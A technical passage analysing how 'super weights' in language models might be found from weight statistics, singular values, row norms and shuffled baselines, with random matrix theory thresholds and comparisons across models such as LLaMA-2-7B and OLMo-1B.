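Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight's large size is not enough to identify it as a super weight. This follows from the table, since zeroing the ten largest weights had no effect. They also note that the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.20) exceed those in OLMo-1B (0.83), but this comparison adds little because the typical size of a weight differs between models.

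The table does not show whether ranking by size misses super weights, because the two methods were applied to different models. In the lower half of the table, the ranking may have missed the super weights, or the models may have none. Distinguishing these explanations requires applying both methods to the same model.

The closest case to this in the table is the pair of related models Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If they share the same super weights, as the original and chat versions of LLaMA-2-7B do, the ranking missed them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Subramanian and colleagues don't report zeroing the three Llama-3-8B coordinates in Llama-3.1, which would have been an easy check. The source of those coordinates is also unclear, because Llama-3-8B is not in the published index.

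A second, more important inconsistency is that Subramanian and colleagues attribute the OLMo coordinates to Yu and colleagues in their results, but write in their methods that they found these coordinates themselves by ranking weights by size. If the description of the methods is right, ranking by size did find super weights in two models, and the upper half of the table is evidence in favour of this method.

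### Activation searches on newer models

Other researchers have recorded activations in some of the models from the lower half of the table. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) set massive activations to zero at either the output or the input of the down-projection and measured perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Original | Zeroed at output | Zeroed at input |
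|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.57 | 1,138,151 | 6.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.94 | 21,601 | 7.15 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.36 | 1,309,212 | 4.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52 | 71,836 | 6.64 |
| GPT-2 | 14.80 | 14.91 | 14.83 |

Raman and colleagues' measurements for Llama-3.2-3B suggest two candidate weights. In layer 2, one hidden unit has a value of −499, while no other exceeds 37 in magnitude. The two largest outputs have magnitudes of about 328 and 303, at coordinates 588 and 1016. When Raman and colleagues removed the input spike, the largest output was 24, so this unit accounts for nearly all of both output spikes. The weights connecting it to the two coordinates must therefore have magnitudes of about 328/499 ≈ 0.66 and 303/499 ≈ 0.61. These are probably among the larger weights in the model, but Subramanian and colleagues don't give the positions of the two weights they zeroed, so we can't tell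 whether they are the same ones.

The last column of the table suggests that neither is a super weight. Zeroing the hidden unit removes the contribution of every weight in its column at the affected tokens, but perplexity rose only from 5.57 to 6.24. Llama-3.2-3B may therefore have no super weight, which would explain why zeroing its two largest weights had no effect.

But there are good reasons not to rely on this result. Removing the input spike also removes the output spikes, so the two interventions should do similar damage, yet one destroys the model and the other barely affects it. LLaMA-2-13B shows the same pattern even though it has a published super weight. One possible factor is that the intervention changes only the extreme values at a few tokens, while zeroing a weight affects every token, but this doesn't explain why the input and output results differ so much. The numbers also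 contain errors, since the paper gives the perplexity of the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B on WikiText as 5.57 in one table and 7.83 in another.

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, removed coordinate 291, which had the largest activations, from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems fell only from 83% to 79%. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked text, the same test reduced accuracy from 83% to 0%. The Llama result shows that the size of an activation can be as misleading as the size of a weight. Raman and colleagues list different coordinates, 788 and 1384, for Llama-3.1-8B's massive activations, so the result doesn't show that removing those two is harmless.

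The clearest success on a newer model is with Qwen3-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Wesel adapted Apple's search to several of these models and found candidates in all of them, but zeroing the candidates stopped only Qwen3-MoE from producing coherent text. The weights responsible are in three experts, in layers 1, 2 and 3. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* independently found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes it produce repetitive, uninformative text, and Wesel reports that these are the same three.

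In Wesel's other models, the activation search also produced false candidates. Some spikes appeared only with Apple's demonstration prompt and disappeared when he averaged over 100 varied prompts. A search should therefore use many prompts, and researchers still have to zero every candidate to see whether it matters.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the largest weights in five models, but none of these studies used activations to find a weight in any of those models and then zeroed it. So it is still unknown whether those models have super weights.

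### Query channels that look ordinary

Simple statistics can also miss important structure in attention matrices. Raman and colleagues looked for query outputs that are consistently large even though the corresponding inputs are not. They use the term "outlier-triggering channels" for the rows of the query matrix that produce these outputs. These channels make up about 1% of the rows, and their means and standard deviations look ordinary. Raman and colleagues replaced every entry in these rows with the mean, then did the same to an equal number of random rows.

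| Model | Original perplexity | Triggering rows replaced | Random rows replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.57 | 38.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.94 | 481 | 7.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.36 | 775 | 4.4 |

The random control makes this experiment better evidence than one that only zeroes large attention entries. The results were similar for key matrices but not for value matrices.

In a rough comparison on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, Raman and colleagues replaced channels of the query, key and value matrices whose weight statistics were more than four standard deviations from normal. This raised perplexity only from 7.83 to 7.92, about as little as replacing random channels did (7.84). Replacing the rows selected from activations did far more damage, although the number of channels replaced may have differed. The same weight statistics worked well for the scale factors in the normalization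 step, where replacing the outliers raised perplexity to 11.4, compared with 7.9 for random scale factors.

If a row's mean and standard deviation are ordinary, so is its norm, because its squared length is n(mean² + standard deviation²). A search for rows with large norms would therefore miss these channels. The rows could still be concentrated in a few entries. In a row of 4,096 Gaussian entries, changing one entry to 20σ shifts the mean by only 0.005σ and raises the standard deviation by only 5%, but it raises the kurtosis from 3 to 35. Raman and colleagues don't report kurtosis or any other concentration measure for these rows, so it isn't known whether such a measure would detect the channels.

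A weight can dominate an output because of the input it multiplies, and no statistic of the row could detect this. Suppose one coordinate of the input is 100 and the other 4,095 are about 1. The ordinary coordinates together contribute about 64σ to an output, while a weight of 3σ on the extreme coordinate contributes 300σ. A Gaussian row contains about 11 weights of at least that size, so only its position makes this one important. Finding it requires knowing which input coordinate is extreme. The row and column norms discussed earlier identify some rogue dimensions from the weights alone, so this doesn't always require running the model.

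### What statistics of the weights can still do

The weights determine what a model does with every input, so it can't be true that they contain no information about which of them matter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a statistic that combines all three matrices of the MLP. For each output coordinate j, they calculate

Mⱼ = Wⱼ₁g₁u₁ᵀ + Wⱼ₂g₂u₂ᵀ + …

and take its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Mⱼ describes how output j depends on the input when SiLU changes almost nothing. In LLaMA-2-7B, the coordinates with exceptionally large norms are exactly those with massive activations. The norm is also immune to the rescaling argument, because multiplying uₖ by 100 and dividing Wⱼₖ by 100 leaves their product unchanged.

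This refutes the strongest version of the activation view, at least for massive activations in this model. The norm identifies a row but not a column. Comparing the sizes of the individual terms, |Wⱼₖ| · ‖gₖ‖ · ‖uₖ‖, might identify the column, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't test this. The norm is also large in the late blocks that cancel the massive activations. No one has published a super weight in those blocks for this model, so each candidate would still have to be tested by zeroing it.

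Within a single matrix, choosing weights by size and choosing them with activations also seem to give partly similar results. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) examined the down-projection that contains LLaMA-2-7B's super weight, using a compression method that takes activations into account when selecting which weights to store separately. The columns of the selected weights closely match those of the super weight and the other outliers. However, the paper doesn't test zeroing each set of weights separately, so the overlap doesn't show which set matters more.

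In practice, weight statistics are mainly useful for making a shortlist of candidates. Computing them requires no text or forward pass, and ruling out a wrong candidate takes only one perplexity test. According to Yu and colleagues, the compression method SqueezeLLM keeps the top 0.05% of outlier weights at full precision, and these always include the super weights. But 0.05% of a down-projection in Llama-7B is still about 22,500 weights, so a useful shortlist needs a more selective measure.

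Concentration measures might provide a useful signal from the weights alone. The evidence so far doesn't count against them, because Subramanian and colleagues ranked weights by size, and Raman and colleagues used means and standard deviations. A large weight in a column of other large weights would rank high by size but have an unremarkable max-to-median ratio, while a smaller weight in a column of tiny ones could have an extreme ratio.

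### Scoring the measures on the same models

To settle this, researchers would have to compare all four measures with activation-based searches on the same models. These should include models that collapse when a published super weight is removed, such as OLMo-1B and Mistral-7B, and the five models in which Subramanian and colleagues tested only the largest weights.

For each model, one would first run the activation search on a few hundred varied texts and zero each candidate separately. The confirmed super weights are those whose zeroing raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. One would then calculate the four measures for every row and column of every down-projection, and take the largest entry of each high-scoring row or column as a candidate. The four measures give only three rankings, because inverse participation ratio and kurtosis rank rows of equal length identically. Weight size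 alone and the combined term |Wⱼₖ| · ‖gₖ‖ · ‖uₖ‖ would serve as baselines.

The most informative result would be how many candidates one has to zero before reaching a confirmed super weight. Zeroing 20 takes minutes and needs only enough text to measure perplexity, but if it takes 20,000, recording activations is clearly better. One should also zero the highest-scoring candidates that the activation search did not find, because that search can miss important weights that don't produce a spike.

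The same experiment would distinguish between the two explanations for the five disputed models. If it confirmed a super weight that is not one of the two largest weights, then the ranking by size missed it. If neither the activation search nor the measures led to a damaging weight, the model probably has no super weight.

The results should be counted by model rather than by weight or row. The index lists 21 super weights in nine models, but they lie in only 18 rows, and six of those rows are in Phi-3-mini. If the results were counted by row, a measure that worked only on Phi-3-mini would seem to succeed a third of the time.

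Confirmed super weights will probably score high in their columns, because the activation search can find only weights that stand out there. The number of harmless weights that score just as high is harder to predict. In OLMo-1B, the 10,000 largest weights are spread over 1,889 output rows, compared with 573 in OLMo-7B, so the number of false candidates may vary widely between models.

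## Whether singular values can reveal a single large weight

If singular values show where a matrix's learned structure is, a super weight should push one of them out of the random bulk. It does so only if it is large enough relative to the matrix's other entries. When those entries are noise, random matrix theory gives the exact size required. In a matrix with the shape of OLMo-1B's down-projections, the weight must be at least 64 times the standard deviation of the other entries, almost twelve times the largest entry expected by chance.

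### The threshold for one planted weight

Take an m × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, and add θ to the entry in row i and column j. Without the noise, this planted weight would be a component of strength θ whose singular vectors each have a single non-zero entry. With the noise, it produces a spectral outlier only if

θ > σ(mn)^(1/4).

The outlier then lies at

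√((θ² + σ²m)(θ² + σ²n)) / θ.

For a smaller θ, the largest singular value stays at the bulk edge, σ(√m + √n), as if the weight were not there.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, established this kind of threshold for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved results for both real and complex noise. The two formulas above are theirs, written in different units. They are exact only for infinitely large matrices but are good approximations when m and n are in the thousands.

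The covariance result offers a short way to derive the threshold. Baik and colleagues consider a table of data with a row for each variable and a column for each observation. Suppose every variable has variance σ² except one. If the table has m rows and n columns, with n at least as large as m, the exceptional variable produces an outlier only if its variance exceeds σ²(1 + √(m/n)). Its row then has a squared length of more than

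σ²n(1 + √(m/n)) = σ²n + σ²√(mn).

The other rows are Gaussian noise, which is statistically the same after any rotation, so the distribution of the singular values depends on the length of the exceptional row but not on how that length is spread among its entries. An ordinary row has a squared length of about σ²n, and a planted weight adds about θ². The weight therefore produces an outlying singular value if θ² exceeds σ²√(mn), which is the threshold above.

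The planted row has a squared length of about θ² + σ²n, and the planted column has a squared length of about θ² + σ²m. The position formula therefore puts the outlier at about the row's length times the column's length, divided by θ.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use a more general argument that works for other kinds of noise. Let s stand for the singular values of the noise alone. They show that an outlier can lie at z only if

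(average of z/(z² − s²) over the m rows) × (average of z/(z² − s²) over the n columns) = 1/θ².

Both averages are over the noise's singular values, and the average for the longer side also includes enough zeros to match that side's length. Both grow as z decreases towards the bulk edge. For Gaussian noise they reach finite limits at the edge, where their product is 1/(σ²√(mn)). For a planted weight below the threshold, the equation requires a larger product, so it has no solution and there is no outlier.

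### Why noise hides the weight

The largest singular value is the most that a matrix can stretch an input of length 1. If the input is 1 at coordinate j and 0 elsewhere, the matrix stretches it to the length of column j. When column j of a 2,048 × 8,192 matrix contains a planted weight of 20σ, that length is about 49σ. But the noise alone stretches some other input to 136σ by combining small contributions from millions of entries. Tilting that input towards coordinate j would gain very little from the planted weight and lose some of the other contributions.

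Whether a planted weight produces an outlier depends on how widely the noise's singular values are spread. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also analyze noise that is a random rotation, whose singular values are all equal. The averages in the equation above then grow without limit near that common value, so a planted weight of any size produces an outlier. For example, a 2,048 × 2,048 rotation scaled so that its entries have standard deviation σ has singular values of 45σ, and adding a weight of 20σ moves the largest one to 56σ. In a Gaussian matrix of the same shape, the edge is at 91σ, and adding a weight of 20σ does not move it.

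The threshold applies to a component's strength, whether the component is a single entry or a pattern spread over the whole matrix. In the 2,048 × 8,192 case, a component of strength 64σ can be one entry of 64σ or a pattern that changes every entry by +σ/64 or −σ/64. Both sides of the dispute can therefore point to convincing examples.

### A 2,048 × 8,192 matrix

Subramanian and colleagues give 2,048 × 8,192 as the shape of OLMo-1B's down-projections, so mn is 2²⁴ and its fourth root is 64. The bulk edge is at 45.3σ + 90.5σ ≈ 136σ. The largest of the 16.8 million entries in a Gaussian matrix of this shape would typically be about 5.5σ.

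A weight of 20σ is therefore far too large to be noise but far too small to produce an outlier singular value. It is still easy to find in the raw matrix. The kurtosis of its row rises from 3 to about 20, more than 300 standard deviations above the value for a random vector. The kurtosis of its column, which is a quarter as long, rises to about 57. The max-to-median ratio of the row's entries is about 30 instead of 5.8. The row's Hoyer sparsity rises much less, from 0.204 to 0.221, but this is still an increase of about seven standard deviations.

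The next table shows what happens as the weight grows. The two percentage columns give the share of each top singular vector's squared length that lies on the planted coordinate.

| Planted weight | Largest singular value | Left vector, on row i | Right vector, on column j | Kurtosis of right vector | Kurtosis of raw row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20σ | 135.8σ | about 0 | about 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 40σ | 135.8σ | about 0 | about 0 | 3 | 221 |
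| 70σ | 136.3σ | 21% | 11% | 106 | 1,149 |
| 80σ | 138.8σ | 45% | 26% | 551 | 1,577 |
| 100σ | 148.1σ | 69% | 46% | 1,715 | 2,476 |
| 200σ | 225.1σ | 94% | 82% | 5,526 | 5,644 |

When the weight is 70σ, the outlying singular value is only half a σ above the edge, so it would be easy to miss in a plot of the singular values, but its singular vectors are already strongly localized. Someone who suspects a large weight should therefore check the vectors for the singular values closest to the edge as well as those for the obvious outliers.

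### When the singular vectors become localized

The percentages in the table come from two further formulas by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. Rewritten for a planted weight, they are

left vector: (θ⁴ − σ⁴mn) / (θ²(θ² + σ²m)),

right vector: (θ⁴ − σ⁴mn) / (θ²(θ² + σ²n)).

Both shares have the same numerator, which is zero exactly at the threshold. The singular vectors therefore start to point to the planted weight just when it becomes large enough for the singular value to leave the bulk. Below the threshold, both shares tend to zero as the matrix grows. The right vector's share is smaller in the example because the planted row contains 8,192 noisy entries and the planted column only 2,048.

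Computing the inverse participation ratio (IPR) or kurtosis of singular vectors seems to combine the strengths of examining the spectrum and examining individual entries. The singular values separate signal from noise, and the entries of the singular vectors show where the signal is. But a single large weight leaves almost no trace in the top singular vectors unless it is large enough to produce an outlier singular value.

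Searching the other singular vectors does not help much either. The squared length of row i is s₁²(u₁)ᵢ² + s₂²(u₂)ᵢ² + …, and a weight of 20σ increases it by about 5%. The squares (u₁)ᵢ², (u₂)ᵢ², … always add up to 1, so the weight can only shift a little of that total towards the components with larger singular values. This change is spread over 2,048 left vectors, so none of them becomes noticeably localized.

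A single large weight is much easier to detect in the raw matrix than in its singular values. After correcting for the number of entries, a single entry is significant at about 6σ, and the kurtosis of a raw row is significant when one of its entries reaches about 7σ. The weight must reach 64σ to show up in the singular values. Between 7σ and 64σ, only the raw rows, columns and entries reveal it. The upper limit is less sharp in a real matrix because its size is finite, and a weight slightly below 64σ can leave a faint trace in the singular vectors.

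Above the threshold, both singular vectors are localized, and the positions of their largest entries give the weight's row and column. But the raw row's kurtosis is still higher than the right singular vector's at every size in the table. The decomposition never has an advantage over looking at the entries directly for finding a single weight in noise.

Larger matrices have higher thresholds. For LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 × 11,008 down-projections, the threshold is 82σ and the edge is at 169σ. Doubling both dimensions of a matrix raises the threshold by a factor of √2 but hardly changes the largest Gaussian entry. So as models grow, there is a wider range of sizes at which a large weight can be detected only from the raw weights.

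### How well real weights fit the assumptions

The calculation assumes that all entries except one are independent Gaussian numbers with the same standard deviation. The distribution of typical weights is close to Gaussian. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a Weibull curve to the middle 80% of the weight magnitudes in each matrix of 12 language models. Its shape parameter is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights, and the medians for MLP matrices were between 1.186 and 1.204. The query and key matrices deviated more, so the Gaussian calculation is less reliable for them.

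The fit excludes the largest 10% of the magnitudes, so it doesn't describe the tail. Ding finds that isolated entries move far out into the tail during training while the middle of the distribution hardly changes. This resembles the planted-weight model, but with more than one planted weight.

Independence is harder to check. *ICQuant* (2025), a study of weight compression, tested whether the largest 6.25% of the weights in each row were spread evenly along it. It divided each row into groups of 256 weights, each of which should contain about 16 of these large weights if the spread is even. Most of the large weights were spread evenly, except in the attention-output matrices. This supports treating the positions within a down-projection's row as random, but it doesn't rule out patterns that extend over many rows.

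The standard deviation also varies within some matrices. In one of Qwen's early MLPs, Ding found a group of unusually small weights, many of which belong to hidden units whose weights are all small. This matters for a super weight whose column is one of the quiet ones. By the argument about lengths, a column produces an outlier if its squared length exceeds σ²m + σ²√(mn). In an ordinary column, the noise supplies σ²m of this. If all the other entries in the column are close to zero, the weight has to supply everything itself, and the threshold becomes

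θ > σ√(m + √(mn)).

If the other entries in its column are very small, a weight has to be larger to stand out in the spectrum: 78σ instead of 64σ for OLMo-1B's down-projections, and 104σ instead of 82σ for LLaMA-2-7B's. However, the weight is then much easier to find with the column's kurtosis or max-to-median ratio.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026) face a similar difficulty in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, where they apply the same threshold to the vectors that attention produces for each token. They study a learned gate that weakens some of the patterns in these vectors. With idealized noise, a pattern's outlier disappears once the gate pushes the pattern's strength below the threshold. But a real gate also changes the noise, so they use the threshold as a reference and measure separately whether the outliers shrink. The same caution is sensible for weight matrices.

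### Other learned components

A trained matrix usually has many spectral outliers, so the singular value produced by the planted weight may not be the largest. At 148σ, it might rank hundredth. A search of only the top few singular vectors would miss it, although its vectors would be just as localized as if the weight were planted in pure noise.

Singular vectors with nearly equal singular values generally mix, so the weight can also mix with learned components of similar strength. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that, in the limit of large matrices, each outlier's singular vectors overlap only with their own component if the strengths differ. In a finite matrix, noise couples two components by roughly σ, so they mix noticeably if their strengths are within about σ of each other.

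Mixing with a single component doesn't hide the weight. Suppose a planted weight of 100σ mixes evenly with a learned pattern of the same strength that is spread over all coordinates. Each of the two left singular vectors then has about 35% of its squared length on the planted row, down from 69% without mixing, and its kurtosis is still above 200. But if the weight mixes evenly with dozens of such patterns, it may not stand out in any single vector, and detecting it would then require the row's leverage score over the whole group.

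Training may produce the super weight together with other structure on the same row or column, whereas the calculation assumes that the planted weight's position is unrelated to the rest of the matrix. If the same row also contains many moderately large weights, they add to its length and can push a singular value past the edge when the super weight alone would not. An outlier singular vector localized on the super weight's row therefore doesn't prove that one weight is responsible.

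### Heavy-tailed entries

Localized singular vectors can appear even if nothing has been learned. When the distribution of the entries has a heavy enough tail, some entries cross the threshold by chance, and each produces an outlier singular value with localized vectors.

Suppose the probability that an entry exceeds x in size falls as 1/x^μ. The largest of N = mn entries then grows in proportion to N^(1/μ), while the threshold grows in proportion to N^(1/4). As the matrix gets bigger, the largest entries eventually exceed the threshold if μ is less than 4, but fall further below it if μ is more than 4. This explains why Martin and Mahoney's heavy-tailed matrices lose their bulk edge only for μ below 4.

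For example, Student's t-distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, has μ = 3 when it has three degrees of freedom. A 2,048 × 8,192 matrix of independent entries from this distribution would contain about 27 entries above 64σ, the largest typically around 190σ. It would therefore have about 27 outlier singular values with localized vectors, and the left vector of the strongest would have over 90% of its squared length on a single row. With five degrees of freedom, the largest entry is typically about 39σ. Only about one such matrix in twelve would have an entry above 64σ, although many of the raw rows would still have extreme kurtosis.

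A localized outlier vector is thus evidence of a large entry, but not of learning. If the matrix's entries are shuffled, the large entry moves to a random position, and a new outlier with equally localized vectors appears there. If a trained matrix has no more localized vectors than its shuffled copy, the sizes of its entries are enough to explain them, and the singular vectors add nothing to a list of the largest weights.

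### Where published super weights fall on this scale

We need a known super weight's size in units of σ to tell whether it is visible in the spectrum, but no published study of super weights seems to report that size. From what Yu and colleagues publish, the weight could be 10σ or 500σ.

The closest we have to a measurement for OLMo-1B is the largest weight magnitude in the model, which Subramanian and colleagues give as 0.83. They don't say whether this weight is one of the two published super weights. A super weight of this size would exceed the 64σ threshold only if σ were below 0.013. It would be visible in the spectrum at σ = 0.01, where it equals 83σ, but not at σ = 0.02, where it equals 42σ.

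They also report that the large weights they tracked in OLMo-1B were on average 58 times as large as the entries next to them. This ratio can't be converted into σ, because the neighbours of a large weight may be smaller than typical weights. The tracked weights had an average magnitude of only 0.206, so the group evidently includes many weights besides the largest ones.

Ding divides the largest entry of each matrix by the 99th percentile of its magnitudes. The median ratio ranges from 6.6 to 27.7 across models. If typical weights are Gaussian, the 99th percentile is 2.58σ, so the medians correspond to entries of about 17σ to 71σ. Most of that range is below the threshold for a large model's MLP matrices. But the highest ratio, in OLMo-7B, is 107, or about 276σ. Such a weight would be far above the threshold in any of the model's MLP or attention matrices, and the corresponding singular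 vectors would be strongly localized.

This shows that some language models contain weights large enough to appear in the spectrum, but those weights may not be super weights. Ding uses the term for extremely large entries and doesn't test what happens when they are removed. The model may also be a different release of OLMo-7B from the one in Apple's index.

LLaMA3-70B is an even more extreme case. *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (2024) reports that the model's weight outliers are usually greater than 90, while the largest weights in the layers it compares from four other models, including LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA2-70B, are all below 1. The paper gives no standard deviations, but a weight must exceed about 124σ to be visible in the singular values of LLaMA3-70B's largest MLP matrices. A weight of 90 would therefore be visible unless σ were above 0.7, which would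 be extraordinarily high. Again, nobody has shown that these outliers are super weights.

The best evidence about published super weights comes from their columns. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compression method that has to treat a few columns separately. It selects raw columns with a max-to-median ratio of at least 1,000, whereas a random column of 4,096 entries has a ratio of about 5.6. This rule alone recovers the published super weights of LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B without running the models.

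In LLaMA-2-7B, one of these columns accounts for 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss caused by compression. To use the ratio as a search method, one would also need to know how many harmless columns reach the same value. Even so, this evidence directly supports testing raw columns, and it partly answers whether a concentration measure can find super weights from the weights alone.

The ratio of 1,000 doesn't determine whether the same weights are visible in the spectrum. If the other entries in the column had the usual size, the weight would have to be at least 674σ, a huge outlier. But the paper describes the entries stored alongside these weights as near zero. If the median entry of the column is 0.02σ, for example, a ratio of 1,000 requires a weight of 20σ, which the spectrum would not reveal.

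It is therefore not established whether any published super weight produces a spectral outlier. A few lines of code could check this for LLaMA-2-7B by dividing the weight at [2533, 7890] in block 1's down-projection matrix by that matrix's standard deviation. A result below 82 would mean the weight is too small to produce an outlier by itself, and a result above 104 would mean it should produce one even if the rest of its column is zero.

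## Whether a large singular value reflects a shared pattern or one heavy row

A singular value above the random bulk can come from a learned direction that involves many coordinates, or from one oversized row, even if that row's weights have nothing in common with those of any other row. The singular vectors and the row norms distinguish the two cases, which the singular values alone cannot do. Shuffling the matrix gives an independent check.

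### Scaling one row of a random matrix

Take an m × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, where m is 2,048 and n is 8,192, and multiply one row by g. The row's squared length rises from about σ²n to g²σ²n. By the rule used above for planted weights, a row produces an outlier if its squared length exceeds σ²n + σ²√(mn). The condition for g is therefore

g² > 1 + √(m/n) = 1.5,

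or g > 1.22. Above this threshold, the outlier lies at

gσ√(n + m/(g² − 1)),

and the share of the left singular vector's squared length that lies on the heavy row is

(1 − (m/n)/(g² − 1)²) / (1 + (m/n)/(g² − 1)).

| g | Largest singular value | Left vector, on the heavy row | Kurtosis of left vector | Largest row norm / median row norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135.8σ | about 0 | 3 | 1.03 |
| 1.1 | 135.8σ | about 0 | 3 | 1.10 |
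| 1.3 | 137.3σ | 35% | 250 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | 148.7σ | 70% | 1,004 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 188.4σ | 90% | 1,649 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 275.7σ | 97% | 1,911 | 3.00 |

The right singular vector is delocalized at every g in the table, with a kurtosis of about 3. At g = 2, 97% of its squared length lies along the heavy row's weights. These weights are random, so it would be a mistake to interpret the right vector as an input feature that the model had learned to detect.

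A heavy column needs a larger g than a heavy row to produce an outlier in this matrix. The condition for a column is g² > 1 + √(n/m) = 3, or g > 1.73. In a square matrix, the threshold is √2 ≈ 1.41 for both rows and columns.

Several heavy rows can be even more misleading than one. Doubling four rows produces four outlying singular values near 188σ. The four rows are statistically interchangeable, so each of the four left singular vectors is a random mixture of them. Each vector looks like a small pattern linking four coordinates, even though the rows are independent. Leverage scores computed over the four vectors correctly identify the heavy rows but don't show whether those rows have anything in common.

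### Three causes of the same singular value

Doubling a row makes it as long as an ordinary row with a planted weight of 157σ. Adding a pattern of strength 157σ instead changes every entry by ±0.038σ, with the signs arranged as in the earlier ±0.1σ example. Doubling the row, planting the weight and adding the pattern each produce an outlying singular value at 188σ, but the matrices are otherwise very different.

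| | One entry of 157σ | One row doubled | Spread pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 188σ | 188σ | 188σ |
| Kurtosis of left vector | 1,649 | 1,649 | 1.4 |
| Kurtosis of right vector | 4,356 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Largest / median row norm | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| Largest / median column norm | 3.6 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Kurtosis of the longest raw row | about 4,600 | 3 | 3 |

A large singular value probably comes from a heavy row if only its left singular vector is localized, and from a heavy column if only the right one is. If both vectors are localized, they suggest one large entry or a small block of large entries. If neither is localized, the pattern is shared across many rows and columns, which is what people usually mean when they call an outlier a learned direction.

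The left vector's kurtosis is the same for one giant entry as for a doubled row, so it is important to score both vectors.

### Which measures detect a heavy row

The kurtosis, max-to-median ratio and Hoyer sparsity of a row's entries don't depend on the row's scale, so they can't show whether the row is heavy.

A heavy row is easy to detect from row norms. The norm of a random row of 8,192 entries varies by only 1/√(2 · 8,192), or about 0.8%. Among 2,048 such rows, the longest is typically about 2.7% longer than the median, and a row more than 3.2% longer is significant after correcting for the number of rows. At g = 1.1, the heavy row is nearly 13 standard deviations too long, but the largest singular value is still at the bulk edge and its left singular vector still looks random. Between g = 1.03 and g = 1.22, the heavy row is visible only in the row norms, just as a planted weight below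 the 64σ threshold is visible only in the raw entries. Row norms in a trained matrix usually vary by more than 0.8%, so the spread of norms within the same matrix is a safer baseline.

A very heavy row also raises the kurtosis of many columns. At g = 10, the heavy row puts an entry of at least 20σ in magnitude in about 370 of the 8,192 columns, and each of these columns has a kurtosis above 50. A search for super weights that scored only columns would return hundreds of candidates, none of them unusual for its row. If many candidates share a row, the row's norm and kurtosis should be checked before each weight is tested separately.

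### Shuffling the matrix

The table of causes depends on formulas for Gaussian noise, which real weights follow only approximately. One can instead build a baseline from the matrix's own weights by shuffling its entries in a way that preserves one possible cause of an outlier and destroys the others, then recomputing the singular values.

| Cause of the outlier | Shuffle all entries | Shuffle within each row | Shuffle within each column |
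|---|---|---|---|
| One giant entry | remains | remains | remains |
| Heavy row | disappears | remains | disappears |
| Heavy column | disappears | disappears | remains |
| Spread pattern | disappears | disappears | disappears |

These results assume that every entry also gets a random sign. A giant entry still produces an outlier wherever it lands. Shuffling all entries scatters a heavy row's 8,192 entries, each about twice the usual size, among nearly 17 million others, where they raise the bulk edge by less than 0.1%. Shuffling within rows preserves the length of every row, so the heavy row still produces an outlier near 188σ with a left vector on the same coordinate. The right vector changes completely because it follows the new order of the row's weights. A spread pattern depends on the arrangement of signs across many rows, which any of the three shuffles destroys.

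The random signs are necessary because shuffling alone preserves averages. Adding 0.038σ to every entry produces a component of strength 157σ and an outlying singular value at 188σ. Shuffling doesn't remove this outlier, but randomizing the signs does. Similarly, if some rows have positive averages and others negative ones, shuffling within rows preserves that pattern unless the signs are also randomized.

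The size of the outlier after shuffling also matters. For example, four identical rows with doubled weights produce one outlier at about 365σ. Shuffling the weights within each row means the rows no longer match, and the largest singular value falls to about 190σ. The row lengths explain the 190σ, and the pattern the rows shared explains the rest. If an outlier exceeds the largest singular value in each of 19 shuffled copies, it is significantly larger than the row lengths can explain, at the 5% level.

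Statisticians have long used a similar method, parallel analysis, to decide how many factors underlie a dataset. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) traces it to a 1965 paper by Horn. The method shuffles each feature of the data separately and keeps components whose singular values exceed those of the shuffled data. If we treat each row of a weight matrix as a feature, this is the same as shuffling within rows. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) showed that parallel analysis reliably selects large components in certain models, because shuffling leaves the noise unchanged but destroys the shared signal. The proof concerns data with many independent samples, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't guarantee the result for trained weights.

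Dobriban also showed that the method misses smaller components. *Nonparametric Identification* explains that strong signals become extra noise when shuffled. For example, if half of a matrix's squared size comes from spread patterns, shuffling all entries raises the noise level by a factor of √2. This moves the edge from 136σ to 192σ, where σ is the original noise level, so a genuine outlier at 188σ would appear to lie inside the bulk. One remedy is to subtract the strongest components before shuffling.

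A quicker check is to divide each row by its length and recompute the singular values. This removes an unusually large singular value caused by one heavy row or a single giant entry, but barely changes one caused by a pattern shared across many rows. It corresponds to analysing correlations instead of covariances, as statisticians do when variables have different units.

### WeightWatcher's correlation traps

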